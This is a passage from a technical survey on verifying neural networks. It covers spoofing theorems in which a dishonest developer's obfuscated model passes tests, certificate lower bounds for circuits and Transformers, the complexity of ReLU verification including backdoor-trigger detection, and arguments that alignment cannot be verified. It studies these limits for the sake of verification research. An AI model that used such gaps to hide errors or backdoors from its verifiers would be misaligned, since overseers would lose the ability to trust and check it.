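If a − r is that large, the tester itself distinguishes the generator's output from random bits. If r − b is that large, someone could use the tester to do so by taking a table of unknown origin, keeping the bits at 1,000 random positions as training labels, and replacing all the others with coin flips. This turns a table from the generator into a spoofed one but leaves a random table random, so the tester's verdicts would distinguish the two. Both cases contradict the assumption.

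### How the proof uses the permanent

To remove the assumption, Moitra and colleagues need a generator whose output provably looks random to every algorithm with a given time limit. Their starting point is related to the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that more computing time lets algorithms solve more problems. Its proof, by diagonalisation, goes through all fast algorithms and defines a function that differs from each one's output on at least one input. Spoofing needs more than one difference per algorithm, because fast algorithms must do little better than guessing on average. This requires an average-case version of the theorem.

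The proof of the average-case version has two cases, depending on whether an efficient algorithm can compute the permanent of a matrix. Nobody has proved which case is true, but the theorem follows in both.

In the first case, the permanent is easy to compute. Because it is #P-complete, an efficient algorithm for it could also count how many of a randomised algorithm's possible sequences of coin flips lead it to output 1. The generator can therefore calculate how every algorithm on a list would guess each bit. Against a single algorithm, it could choose the less likely guess. Against k algorithms, it keeps a score for each, equal to its right guesses minus its wrong ones, and picks the bit that keeps the sum of the squared scores smallest. Each new bit adds at most k to this sum, so after N bits no score exceeds √(kN). With 100 algorithms and a billion keys, the highest possible score at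 a given position in the table is about 316,000, so no algorithm is right for more than about 50.02% of the keys.

In the second case, no efficient algorithm can compute the permanent, and the labels come from permanents. The proof uses a matrix size at which computing permanents takes slightly longer than the tester's limit but is still feasible for the developer. Such a size exists for infinitely many n because the permanent of an m × m matrix is a simple combination of m permanents of (m − 1) × (m − 1) matrices, so increasing the size by one cannot turn a trivial computation into an impossible one.

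That alone would show only that some matrices of this size are hard, and the proof also requires random ones to be hard. The permanent of an m × m matrix is a polynomial of degree m in its entries, so it can be computed from the permanents of m + 1 other matrices, each of which is random when taken alone. For a 5 × 5 matrix, an algorithm that is wrong on 1% of random matrices would get all six permanents right at least 94% of the time. An algorithm that works for most random matrices can therefore be turned into one that works for all of them.

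Finally, each label is the parity of bits from many permanents, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd. This makes it hard to do even slightly better than guessing. If someone could predict each bit with 90% accuracy, and the errors were independent, they would predict the parity of 20 bits with only 50.6% accuracy. A tester that recognised spoofed tables could predict these labels too accurately in too little time, which contradicts the hardness of the permanent.

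### Sizes in practice

The weak theorem has little direct application at practical sizes. With n training examples and a tester that runs in time n², the developer in the first case of the proof searches through n¹² keys, which is 10³⁶ keys when n = 1,000. The list of algorithms that the generator defeats also grows extremely slowly, because it contains only programs of at most ln ln n bits, or about three bits when n is a billion. Every program eventually appears on the list, but any program that people use appears only when n is far too large to occur in practice.

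The theorem therefore does not show that any particular test would fail on an existing network. The toy version supports a more practical conclusion if we accept that the output of standard cryptographic generators looks random, because in that version the developer only needs to try more keys than the tester can.

### Why the strong theorem needs an assumption

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Checking a model against the target on every valid input takes exponential time but little memory, since the algorithm can reuse the same space for each input. If P equalled PSPACE, an algorithm could do this check in polynomial time. Moitra and colleagues note that a tester could then find a good approximation of the target and estimate the model's accuracy over the whole distribution.

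A strong theorem without assumptions would therefore prove that P and PSPACE differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. For the inputs in the strong theorem, even P = NP would remove the barrier, because anyone could then find valid signatures efficiently and use them to generate new inputs.

The weak theorem would hold even if P equalled PSPACE. The permanent would then be easy to compute, so the first case of the proof would apply. An efficient test would exist for each of the theorem's targets, but it would take more time than the tester is allowed.

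### If the verifier can replay the training run

In the strong theorem, one random bit decides whether the training program outputs a generalising model or a spoofed one. Publishing the data and the training program does not reveal that bit. If the developer also discloses the random choices, a verifier can rerun the program, confirm that it produces the released model and see which kind of model it is.

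This is an extreme case of Neyman's question about whether a short digest could replace the full record of training. Here the digest could be one bit, but a verifier who did not trust the developer would also need the other random choices to check it.

Replaying the run helps only if the verifier understands the training program. A dishonest developer could submit a program that already contains the finished model and prints it. The replay would match, but the verifier would learn nothing new. A disclosure rule would therefore need to restrict what counts as a training program, for instance to a standard version of gradient descent whose random choices come from someone other than the developer. This would make deliberate errors much harder to hide, though the developer could still influence the model by selecting the data.

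### What fresh samples change

With one fresh labelled example, a tester can win the game 75% of the time by calling the model spoofed if it gets the example wrong and good otherwise. With ten examples, the tester's accuracy is 99.95%. Rarer errors take more examples to find. In the strong theorem, the examples don't need labels because the correct label is always 1.

More generally, strong spoofing depends on new inputs being hard to obtain. Suppose the tester could generate them, and the developer's training program also worked on samples half as large. The tester could run that program on half of the training data and check the resulting model on the other half. After a few attempts it would have a reliable model, which it could compare with the released one on new inputs. In the weak theorem, the tester can obtain inputs but doesn't have time to run the developer's training program.

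*A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) examines whether new samples are hard to generate in a setting that does not involve signatures. In the task it studies, called learning to sample, an algorithm receives a distribution's parameters and some independent samples, and must produce a new sample from nearly the same distribution. Ising models come from statistical physics and describe many interacting variables, each equal to +1 or −1. Hardness in such models would suggest that the difficulty can arise in distributions that nobody designed for cryptography. The analogy with spoofing is incomplete because an ordinary Ising model gives every combination of values a nonzero probability, so there are no invalid inputs to recognise.

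For many real models, verifiers do not need an algorithm to generate inputs, because they can collect new ones. Hospitals produce new scans every day, and cameras can record new road scenes. The strong theorem's premise is more realistic for the drug company's treatment model, where fresh evidence may require another clinical trial, or for very rare road conditions.

### Consequences for error bounds computed from weights

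Moitra and colleagues also asked whether some efficiently computable function of a network's parameters always controls its generalisation error. The bounds from norms and compression in the previous section are attempts to find such a function. A neural network can carry out any efficient program with a moderate increase in size, so the spoofing theorems apply to networks too.

Suppose that a function B, computed efficiently from the weights and the training data, is never smaller than the model's true error. In the strong theorem's game, B must be at least 50% for every spoofed model, so a tester that calls a model good whenever B is below 50% would be right about every spoofed model. If B were below 50% for a share q of the generalising models, the tester's overall accuracy would be (1 + q)/2. The theorem limits this to 2/3, so q can be at most 1/3. For at least two-thirds of the generalising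 models, B would therefore be at least 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, even though these models make no errors.

Computing time is the only obstacle in strong spoofing, unlike in the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues. The tester has enough information, and with unlimited time it could check every valid input.

The strong theorem still allows a bound that is informative for ordinarily trained networks and useless for obfuscated ones, and it allows a verifier that rejects any model it cannot analyse. An honest developer in the theorem's game could release a program that always outputs 1, and anyone could see that it was correct. Such a verifier would reject the spoofed models, but it would also reject accurate models whose developers had chosen to obfuscate them.

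## How many labelled examples are needed to certify a model

The testers in the spoofing theorems lacked either new inputs or correct labels. Suppose instead that a verifier can choose any input and look up its correct label, and wants to show that a model is right on every possible input. This goal makes sense only where rules determine the answer, as in arithmetic or tax law. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should meet this standard in deductive reasoning. It accepts that the standard is out of reach for tasks such as image recognition, where only examples define the right answer.

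Their main reason is that developers of general-purpose systems do not know which inputs users will supply. A model that is right on every input makes no errors on any distribution. In one of their examples, the rules "the first number is at least as large as the second" and "the first number is larger" differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one in 4.3 billion random pairs of 32-bit numbers. A model that should have learned the first rule but learned the second would pass almost any random test. But if a shop used it to check whether payments cover bills, it would reject every customer who paid the exact amount.

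György and colleagues acknowledge that developers may gradually remove most such mistakes by adding data and benchmarks. But they argue that as systems gain more autonomy, even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe.

Telling the two rules apart reliably takes billions of random examples, but a single chosen example, such as 7 and 7, is enough.

### Certificates made of examples

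One example is enough there because only two rules are possible. In general, let H be a hypothesis class and f the target function. A set S of correctly labelled inputs is a certificate for f in H if every function in H that agrees with f on S agrees with f everywhere. The certificate size, cert(f, H), is the number of examples in the smallest such set.

A verifier who has a certificate and knows that the model belongs to H only needs to run the model on S. If every answer is correct, the model is right on all inputs. This conclusion is certain regardless of how the examples were drawn, even if the developer trained the model on S.

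The idea comes from research on teaching. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, independently asked how many examples a teacher must show so that every learner who fits them learns the target function. Such a set of examples is now usually called a teaching set. Goldman and Kearns defined the teaching dimension of a class as the largest certificate size of any function in the class.

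*The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) explains that threshold rules, which have VC dimension 1, have a teaching dimension of 2 on a grid of points. The teacher shows the last negative point and the first positive one, and only one rule fits both.

Goldman and Kearns get a very different result for another class of VC dimension 1. With 1,000 inputs, the class contains the function that labels them all positive and, for each input, a function that labels only that input negative. Certifying the all-positive function takes all 1,000 examples, because if any input is left out, the function that labels it negative still fits the rest. Each of the other functions needs only one example, its negative input. Removing the all-positive function therefore reduces the teaching dimension from 1,000 to 1. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) mentions an infinite class,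 also of VC dimension 1, in which no function has a finite certificate.

A small certificate can also be hard to find. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding whether a function has a certificate of a given size is NP-complete, even when the input lists every function in the class. A simple greedy method finds a certificate within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size, but its running time grows with the number of functions, which is enormous for neural networks.

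### Why one example may eliminate only one alternative

The argument about the all-positive function is a special case of what Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) call the disjoint-disagreement principle in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. Suppose H contains the target f and 2ᵗ alternatives. Each alternative differs from f on at least one input, and no two differ from f on the same input. A labelled example rules out an alternative only if the alternative gets that example wrong, so each example rules out at most one. Any set of fewer than 2ᵗ examples therefore leaves at least one wrong function that fits them all, so cert(f, H) ≥ 2ᵗ.

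We construct the alternatives by choosing t of the n input bits, whose 2ᵗ possible settings divide the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks. For each block, we define a function that equals f outside the block and is constant inside it, with the constant chosen to disagree with f on at least half of the block. We still have to work out how much larger a model must be to include such an exception.

### One extra gate or attention head

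A threshold gate, much like a simple artificial neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed value. A threshold circuit connects such gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

A single gate can recognise a block. For instance, a gate that outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 does so only for the input 101. If this gate feeds into the output gate with a large enough weight, it overrides the circuit's answer only on that block. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis conclude that if a circuit with s gates and depth at most d (where d ≥ 2) computes f, then certifying f among circuits with s + 1 gates and the same depth limit takes at least 2ᵗ examples, for any t up to n. When t = n, every block is a single input, so the certificate must contain all 2ⁿ inputs.

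The certificate may have been much smaller for the smaller class. For example, two gates are needed to compute the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its n input bits is 1, or when all of them are. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that this function's certificate size among two-gate circuits is n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2. For n = 20, that is 232 examples, which are the inputs with 0, 1, 2, 19 or 20 ones. Among three-gate circuits, the same function needs all 1,048,576 inputs.

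Every finite class H contains a function with a small certificate. To find one, pick an input on which the functions disagree, keep only those that give the less common answer, and repeat until one function is left. Each step removes at least half of the functions, so the last one has a certificate of at most log₂|H| examples. For threshold circuits with polynomially many gates, this bound is polynomial in the input length n.

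In a class of threshold circuits, however, a target can have a small certificate only if it needs every gate that the class allows, but developers usually train networks much larger than the task requires. A single threshold gate can compare two 32-bit numbers, so certifying this comparison even among two-gate circuits takes all 2⁶⁴ inputs. Testing them at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. If each gate can have only two inputs, recognising a block takes more gates, and with k extra gates a certificate needs at least about 2^(k/4) examples, until the bound reaches 2ⁿ.

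Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its attention heads let each position in the input use information from other positions, and its residual coordinates are the numbers that carry intermediate results from layer to layer. After adding one attention head in the last layer and six residual coordinates, certifying any function that the original architecture could compute takes at least 2ᵗ examples. Some of these functions had certificates of polynomial size before the addition.

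Four of the new coordinates record whether each position matches the block's pattern, fails to match it, or is irrelevant. The extra head gives mismatches the highest score, so it reads a mismatch if there is one and a match otherwise. Its output shows whether the input belongs to the block, and the last two coordinates carry this result to the end of the network, where it overrides the original answer. The theorem covers an idealised Transformer whose heads average only the highest-scoring positions, while heads in ordinary language models give some weight to every position they can read.

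### Allowing some mistakes

Letting the verifier accept a model that is wrong on a few inputs helps very little if the limit on mistakes is fixed, or even if it grows polynomially with n. The proof still works using alternatives with slightly larger blocks. With 40 input bits there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. If the verifier allows up to 1,000 mistakes, blocks of 2,048 inputs are large enough, since each alternative is wrong on at least 1,024 inputs in its block. There are 2²⁹ such blocks, so the certificate still needs at least 2²⁹ examples, or about 537 million.

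If the limit is instead an error rate ε, with all inputs weighted equally, far fewer examples are needed. Suppose some functions in H fit the examples chosen so far but have an error rate above ε. Because each of these functions is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, there is an input that more than a fraction ε of them get wrong. If the verifier always adds such an input as the next example, at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵏ of these functions remain after k examples, and none remain once k exceeds ln|H|/ε. For models of 10,000 bits and ε = 1%, about 693,000 examples are enough.

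This is nearly the same formula as the Occam bound, without the term for the chance of an unlucky sample. For one finished model, making no errors on about 300 fresh random examples would be enough to support the same 1% limit at 95% confidence. But the longer list works for every model in the class, including models whose developers have seen it.

But with 40 input bits, a model with a 1% error rate can be wrong on 11 billion inputs. Those might all be inputs that users supply often, like the exact payments in the comparison example.

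### Transformers trained to check sums

The alternatives in these proofs are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked at errors in trained models. They trained Transformers with about 205,000 parameters to check binary addition. Given numbers a and b and a proposed sum z, the model should accept if z = a + b and reject otherwise. To make the models as reliable as possible, they also supplied the correct sum bits and carries during training.

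They reserved a quarter of all pairs (a, b) for testing. The examples for each pair were the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. They accepted a model only once it made no errors on two fixed sets of up to 20,000 pairs each, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. They then ran 150 accepted models at each of three bit lengths on the full test set.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Models with errors | Median errors among them | Most errors | Fewest examples that expose all of them |
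|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 29 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 292 | 40 |

The validation check at 12 bits had 280,000 examples, and the faulty models passed it because their errors were rare. A faulty model with the median number of errors would have about a 93% chance of passing a new random check of that size, and the worst model would have about a 25% chance.

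At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models were wrong on the same test example, so exposing them all takes ten examples. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models had entirely separate errors. The right examples could be chosen only because the full test had already shown where the errors were. Without that knowledge, a verifier sampling the 10-bit test set at random would need 3,010,601 examples, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten models. The number is this high mainly because one model made only one error, which is as hard to find by random checks as a single faked interval in a training run.

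A more targeted search helps somewhat. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis kept only the correct sums and those with a flip in one of the three highest bits. At 10 bits, this reduces the test set to a third of its size and keeps 65 of the 72 errors. At 12 bits, however, one faulty model made no errors in the smaller set, so sampling from that set could not detect the model's errors.

### Whether training produces such alternatives

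The lower bounds count every function that an architecture can compute, but training may never reach most of them. For example, a network that checks sums correctly except when a = 1011001110 seems more likely to have been tampered with than to have been produced by gradient descent. If a verifier could rule out such functions, a much smaller certificate might be enough. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier in this way.

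György and colleagues give a case in which a small training set can guarantee a correct model. Maximum-margin training chooses the linear rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. For any linear rule on d input bits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which this method learns exactly the right rule. Comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 input bits, so at most 130 examples are needed. If a proof of training showed that the developer had run this method to completion on that set, the verifier would know the model was right on all 2⁶⁴ inputs. The set depends on the learning method, though, and György and colleagues expect the same examples to work very poorly for a multilayer network.

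The training program can also make exact learning harder. Multilayer networks trained by gradient descent usually start out favouring neither label and no input position. Swapping the two numbers and flipping every label turns the rule "at least as large" into "larger", so nothing in such a program favours the correct rule over the other until the training data include a tie. György and colleagues prove that these networks need on the order of 2^(d/2) uniformly random examples to learn the correct rule reliably.

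The addition experiment gives mixed evidence on the objection. Most of the models made no test errors (149, 140 and 106 out of 150), although the same architecture could represent an enormous number of models that add incorrectly. But the errors were spread over many inputs, which is evidence against the idea that training confines mistakes to a few predictable cases.

The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because errors this rare would seldom coincide anyway. If the 72 errors at 10 bits had fallen at random in the test set, the chance of any two falling on the same example would be below 0.1%. At 12 bits, where the models' errors covered 2,515 different examples, that chance would be about 5%, yet some of the models did share errors. Training therefore seems to make errors more likely on certain inputs, as the concentration of errors in the high bits also suggests.

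The experiment cannot show how certificate size grows for trained models, because it covers only three bit lengths and the number of examples needed to expose the faulty models cannot exceed the number of faulty models found. The test set also includes only a small part of the possible inputs, about 3.1 million out of 2.1 billion at 10 bits. Models that passed may therefore fail on untested inputs, where models with no errors in common on the test set may also share some.

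Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that verifiers might do better with counterexamples from a trusted source. In Dana Angluin's 1988 model of exact learning, a learner can propose a hypothesis and receive an input on which the hypothesis fails, if one exists. If a network errs on only one of 2⁶⁴ inputs, the source could not realistically find that input by trying them and would have to work from the weights.

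## Proving a property for every possible input

Formal verification uses a network's weights to prove a statement about every input in a region, without trying the inputs one by one. The verifier specifies which inputs to consider and which outputs are acceptable. A software tool then looks for either a counterexample or a proof that all these inputs give acceptable outputs. A tool is complete if it always finds one or the other, given enough time.

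A common requirement is robustness. For a given scan and tolerance ε, the network must assign the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the scan's by at most ε. Another is monotonicity. For instance, a credit-risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The verifier can check both properties without any correct labels, so neither shows that a model is accurate. For example, a network that misses edema in a scan and in every image within ε of it still meets the robustness requirement for that scan.

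A proof that a model is right everywhere is possible only where rules determine the right answer, which excludes edema.

### Writing a formula as a network

Most of the complexity results concern networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why proofs about such networks can be hard, consider four clauses about two variables, a and b, which can each be true (1) or false (0):

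(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b).

Every assignment breaks exactly one of the four clauses, so none satisfies all four. For example, a = 1 and b = 0 breaks "not a or b".

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how to turn such a formula into a network whose output counts the satisfied clauses. For the input a, the network computes a score for "a", 2(a − ½) limited to the range from 0 to 1, and a score for "not a", 2(½ − a) limited to the same range. It scores b in the same way. Two ReLUs are enough for each score, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) limits z to this range. The network then adds the scores of the two terms in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and outputs the total over all clauses.

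The inputs can also be numbers other than 0 and 1. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.8 for "a", 0.6 for "not b" and 0 for the other two terms. The clauses contribute 0.8, 1, 0 and 0.6, so the output is 2.4. Rounding the inputs to 1 and 0 raises the output to 3. Wurm proves that rounding never lowers the output, so the output can reach 4 only if some assignment satisfies all four clauses, and no assignment does in this example.

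Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, found an error in a classic proof from 2017. The proof used a condition meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but every number between 0 and 1 also satisfies it. They supply a condition that works, and later proofs reach the same conclusion by other methods.

The example needs 17 nodes besides the inputs. By the same count, a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 nodes, but its variables have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies the whole formula is NP-complete when each clause has three terms, although a fast algorithm exists for two. A tool that could efficiently decide, for any given ReLU network, whether it can reach a given output would also solve the three-term problem efficiently.

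### Harder questions about a network

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether some input in a region produces an output in a given range. It is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A list of which ReLUs are active serves as a witness, because the network is linear once these are fixed, and linear programming can efficiently find a suitable input with those ReLUs active or show that none exists. Deciding whether every input in the region produces an output in the range (an interval property) is co-NP-complete.

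Wurm's classification also covers questions that combine "there is" with "for every". These questions belong to the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and co-NP and rises one level each time a question switches between the two phrases. Another group of questions concerns uncertain weights.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can any input in the region give an unsafe output? | there is an input | NP-complete |
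| Are the outputs safe for all inputs in the region? | for every input | co-NP-complete |
| Does some patch, with pixels from a finite set of values, force a chosen label on every image? | there is a patch such that, for every image | complete for the second level |
| Can a small change alter the label of every input? | for every input, there is a change | at most the second level |
| Can weights within stated tolerances give an unsafe output? | there are weights and an input | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

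The patch question describes a backdoor, in which a network behaves normally unless an image contains a particular trigger. Wurm proves that this question is harder than checking robustness, in that no method making polynomially many calls to a robustness checker can settle it for every network unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely. Among the questions he studies that combine the two phrases, this is the only one he proves complete for its level. He shows only that the others are no harder than the level he gives.

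The result depends on the patch having a finite set of possible pixel values. In the formula network, setting a to ½ gives both "a" and "not a" a score of zero, which no true-or-false value can do. With a and b both at ½, the output of the example is 0. Wurm suggests this may help explain why backdoor detectors that search over continuous pixel values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is not known whether the continuous version is as hard as the finite one.

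A requirement that is easier to check may also be less useful. Suppose a lender wants to show that a score does not depend on a protected attribute. Checking that the attribute has no effect is co-NP-complete, but nearly every trained network would fail this test because of a tiny dependence. A more practical requirement is that for every applicant in one group, some applicant in the other group gets nearly the same score, and vice versa. This requirement combines "for every" with "there is", and current tools cannot check it directly.

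Uncertain weights matter when memory errors alter a stored network or when analogue chips reproduce its weights imprecisely. If an input of 1 passes through uncertain weights u and then v, the output is uv. Checking whether the output can equal 1 means solving uv = 1, which is not a linear equation. Deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers is a problem in the existential theory of the reals. This general problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

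Wurm proves that the question is complete for this class even if the network has no ReLUs and the tolerances are very small. The same networks would be easy to verify if their weights were known. His proof requires the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional networks do. He leaves open whether the question is as hard when each weight appears only once.

### Rounded arithmetic

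These results treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification, which is NP-complete in exact arithmetic, may have a different complexity in rounded arithmetic. Wurm reports that they found it to be PSPACE-complete if the specification can refer to individual bits.

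Rounding can also make a proof that holds in exact arithmetic fail for the program that runs. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use, which computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output of about 0.93749994.

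### Whether random noise makes verification easy

The hard networks might depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which ordinary training would be unlikely to produce. Smoothed analysis tests such explanations by examining how long an algorithm takes, on average, when random noise slightly changes the numbers in a problem that an adversary has chosen. It helped explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice, although some problems make it very slow.

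Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that adding random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, no verification tool that is always correct runs in polynomial time on average for every choice of original network.

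Soltanalian's proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or none satisfies more than 90% of them. The proof needs a gap of more than one clause because the combined effect of the noise grows with the size of the network, so in a large network it could outweigh the effect of a single clause. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard even with this larger gap.

In his network, each satisfied clause adds ⅓ to the output. With 1,000 clauses, the highest possible output is 333.3 if all the clauses can be satisfied at once, and at most 300 otherwise. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of 16.7 on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about 8.6 on average. The margin and this bound on the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise rarely changes the answer, however large the network is.

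The theorem weakens the argument that small irregularities in trained weights guarantee easy verification. But the adversary still chooses the network's overall structure, and Soltanalian cautions that his result does not predict how long verification tools take on trained networks.

### What current tools can handle

According to Manino and colleagues, the most effective tools combine bounds on the network's outputs with a search method called branch and bound. For example, if a and b range from 0 to 1 in the four-clause network, each clause can contribute at most 1, so a simple bound allows an output of 4. The tool then splits each variable's range at ½, which creates four regions. When a and b are both at least ½, the scores for "not a" and "not b" are 0, so the clause "not a or not b" contributes nothing and the output is at most 3. A different clause contributes nothing in each of the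 other three regions, so the four bounds together prove that the output never reaches 4.

This method may need 2ⁿ regions for n variables, but some problems need very few splits. In a small region around one scan, for instance, many ReLUs may stay active or inactive throughout, so the method need not split on them. Manino and colleagues report that robustness tools can handle networks with more than a million neurons, although going beyond a few million remains difficult.

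These tools usually analyse an idealised network with exact arithmetic. To test whether general software verifiers could check the code that actually runs, Manino and colleagues built a benchmark of 912 problems written in C, each with a known answer. The problems range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Some of the networks encode logical formulas in much the same way as Wurm's.

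On average, the eight verifiers tested answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They reached no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The verifiers had improved unevenly over the years, and most got much better at these tasks after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

### Ranking policies by how closely they agree

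Formal verification can also compare networks with each other, which doesn't require a description of the right answer. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to policies, which are networks that choose actions and are trained by rewarding good results. They assume that good policies tend to make similar decisions, while bad ones can go wrong in many different ways. If so, policies that agree on unfamiliar inputs are more likely to perform well on them.

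For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a region Ψ of possible inputs, they define the disagreement as

α(N₁, N₂) = the largest distance between N₁(x) and N₂(x) for any x in Ψ.

To find α, the largest amount by which two networks' outputs can differ, a verification tool checks whether the difference can ever reach a given amount. If it can, the next check uses a larger amount, and otherwise a smaller one. Each network's score is the average of its α values with the other networks. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats until the remaining scores are similar or it reaches a set number of rounds. Sixteen networks form 120 pairs, so ten checks per pair would take 1,200 calls to the tool.

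Amir and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, Cartpole, a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained 16 policies on a short platform, then compared their decisions on a region that included positions up to about four times as far from the centre. The method kept three policies. In 20,000 tests on a long, shifted platform, five of the 16 did well, including all three that were kept. Three policies chosen at random would all be among those five with a probability of 1 in 56.

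Aurora is a policy that decides how fast to send data over the internet. In training, it started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the connection's capacity. The new region included starting rates of up to eight times the capacity, which can cause heavy data loss. Of 16 policies that had done well in training, seven coped with the new conditions. The method removed the other nine and ended with the best policy. The first four it removed were the four worst, which had a 1 in 1,820 chance of happening if the four were chosen at random. The removed policies also did badly when the researchers drew inputs from the region in other ways.

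In the third task, Mountain Car, a policy has to drive a car out of a valley. Here too, the policies the method kept did better in unfamiliar conditions than those it removed.

The researchers also replaced the verification tool with gradient search, which adjusts an input step by step to find disagreement. This was faster but often missed the largest disagreements, and in most cases it kept policies that generalised poorly. This suggests that the exact calculation contributed to the results.

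The calculation proves only that the networks agree to within a stated distance. Concluding that they are likely to be right requires an assumption about training, which can fail when networks share a mistake. If all 16 Cartpole policies had failed on the long platform in the same way, their disagreement scores would have been low. Bounding the networks' error would require knowing that one of them is accurate throughout the region, as with any reference model.

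The tasks were also small. Cartpole has four input numbers and Aurora has 30, while a scan has many thousands of pixels. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) continued this work with the same assumption and repeated filtering.

### Arguments that nobody can verify alignment

Some researchers argue that no general method could verify the alignment of an advanced AI system. Many of their arguments start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

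Suppose the property is that a program never issues a dangerous command. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then issues such a command. The new program is unsafe exactly when M finishes. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is unsafe could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this reasoning to alignment and conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

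*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues more broadly that a system cannot be fully general and also have a lasting certificate of safety. For systems with unlimited inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The paper extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, because whether a change preserves safety is also a property of the program's behaviour, and so Rice's theorem applies under certain conditions. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using a second AI system to check the first does not help, because a checker capable enough for the job would need checking too.

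In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses these computational limits as part of a wider argument against treating alignment as a problem that researchers could solve once and for all. He cites results showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that verification problems for some idealised Transformers are even harder. He accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrow tasks may be verifiable. He objects to guarantees for systems that operate in open-ended conditions, where even very rare failures add up when millions of people use them.

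### Replies to these arguments

One reply to the argument from Rice's theorem is that the model is not an arbitrary program with unlimited memory. A fixed ReLU network always finishes, and verifying an interval property of it is co-NP-complete, which is hard but decidable. Verification is also decidable for a language model with limits on the length of its input and output. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and exactly 1,000 tokens of input, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible inputs. That is too many to check one by one, but a better method might need less computation. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the model can run other programs and store unlimited data.

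Gumbau Mezquita agrees that an algorithm can decide safety for any one fixed, finite system, but argues that a general system needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might run on. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, shows that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure. But a developer who wants to certify one release on known hardware does not need such an algorithm. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for a system that changes itself, because the certificate for one version may not cover the next.

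Even there, Gumbau Mezquita concludes more than he proves. He proves that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the next change preserves safety, but concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. A system might be able to rewrite everything except a final filter that blocks all commands outside an approved list. Its behaviour could keep changing, yet a single proof about the filter would show that it will never issue any other command. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as giving up some generality, because the system can't make every possible change to itself. It does, but it gives up much less than a system that stops changing altogether.

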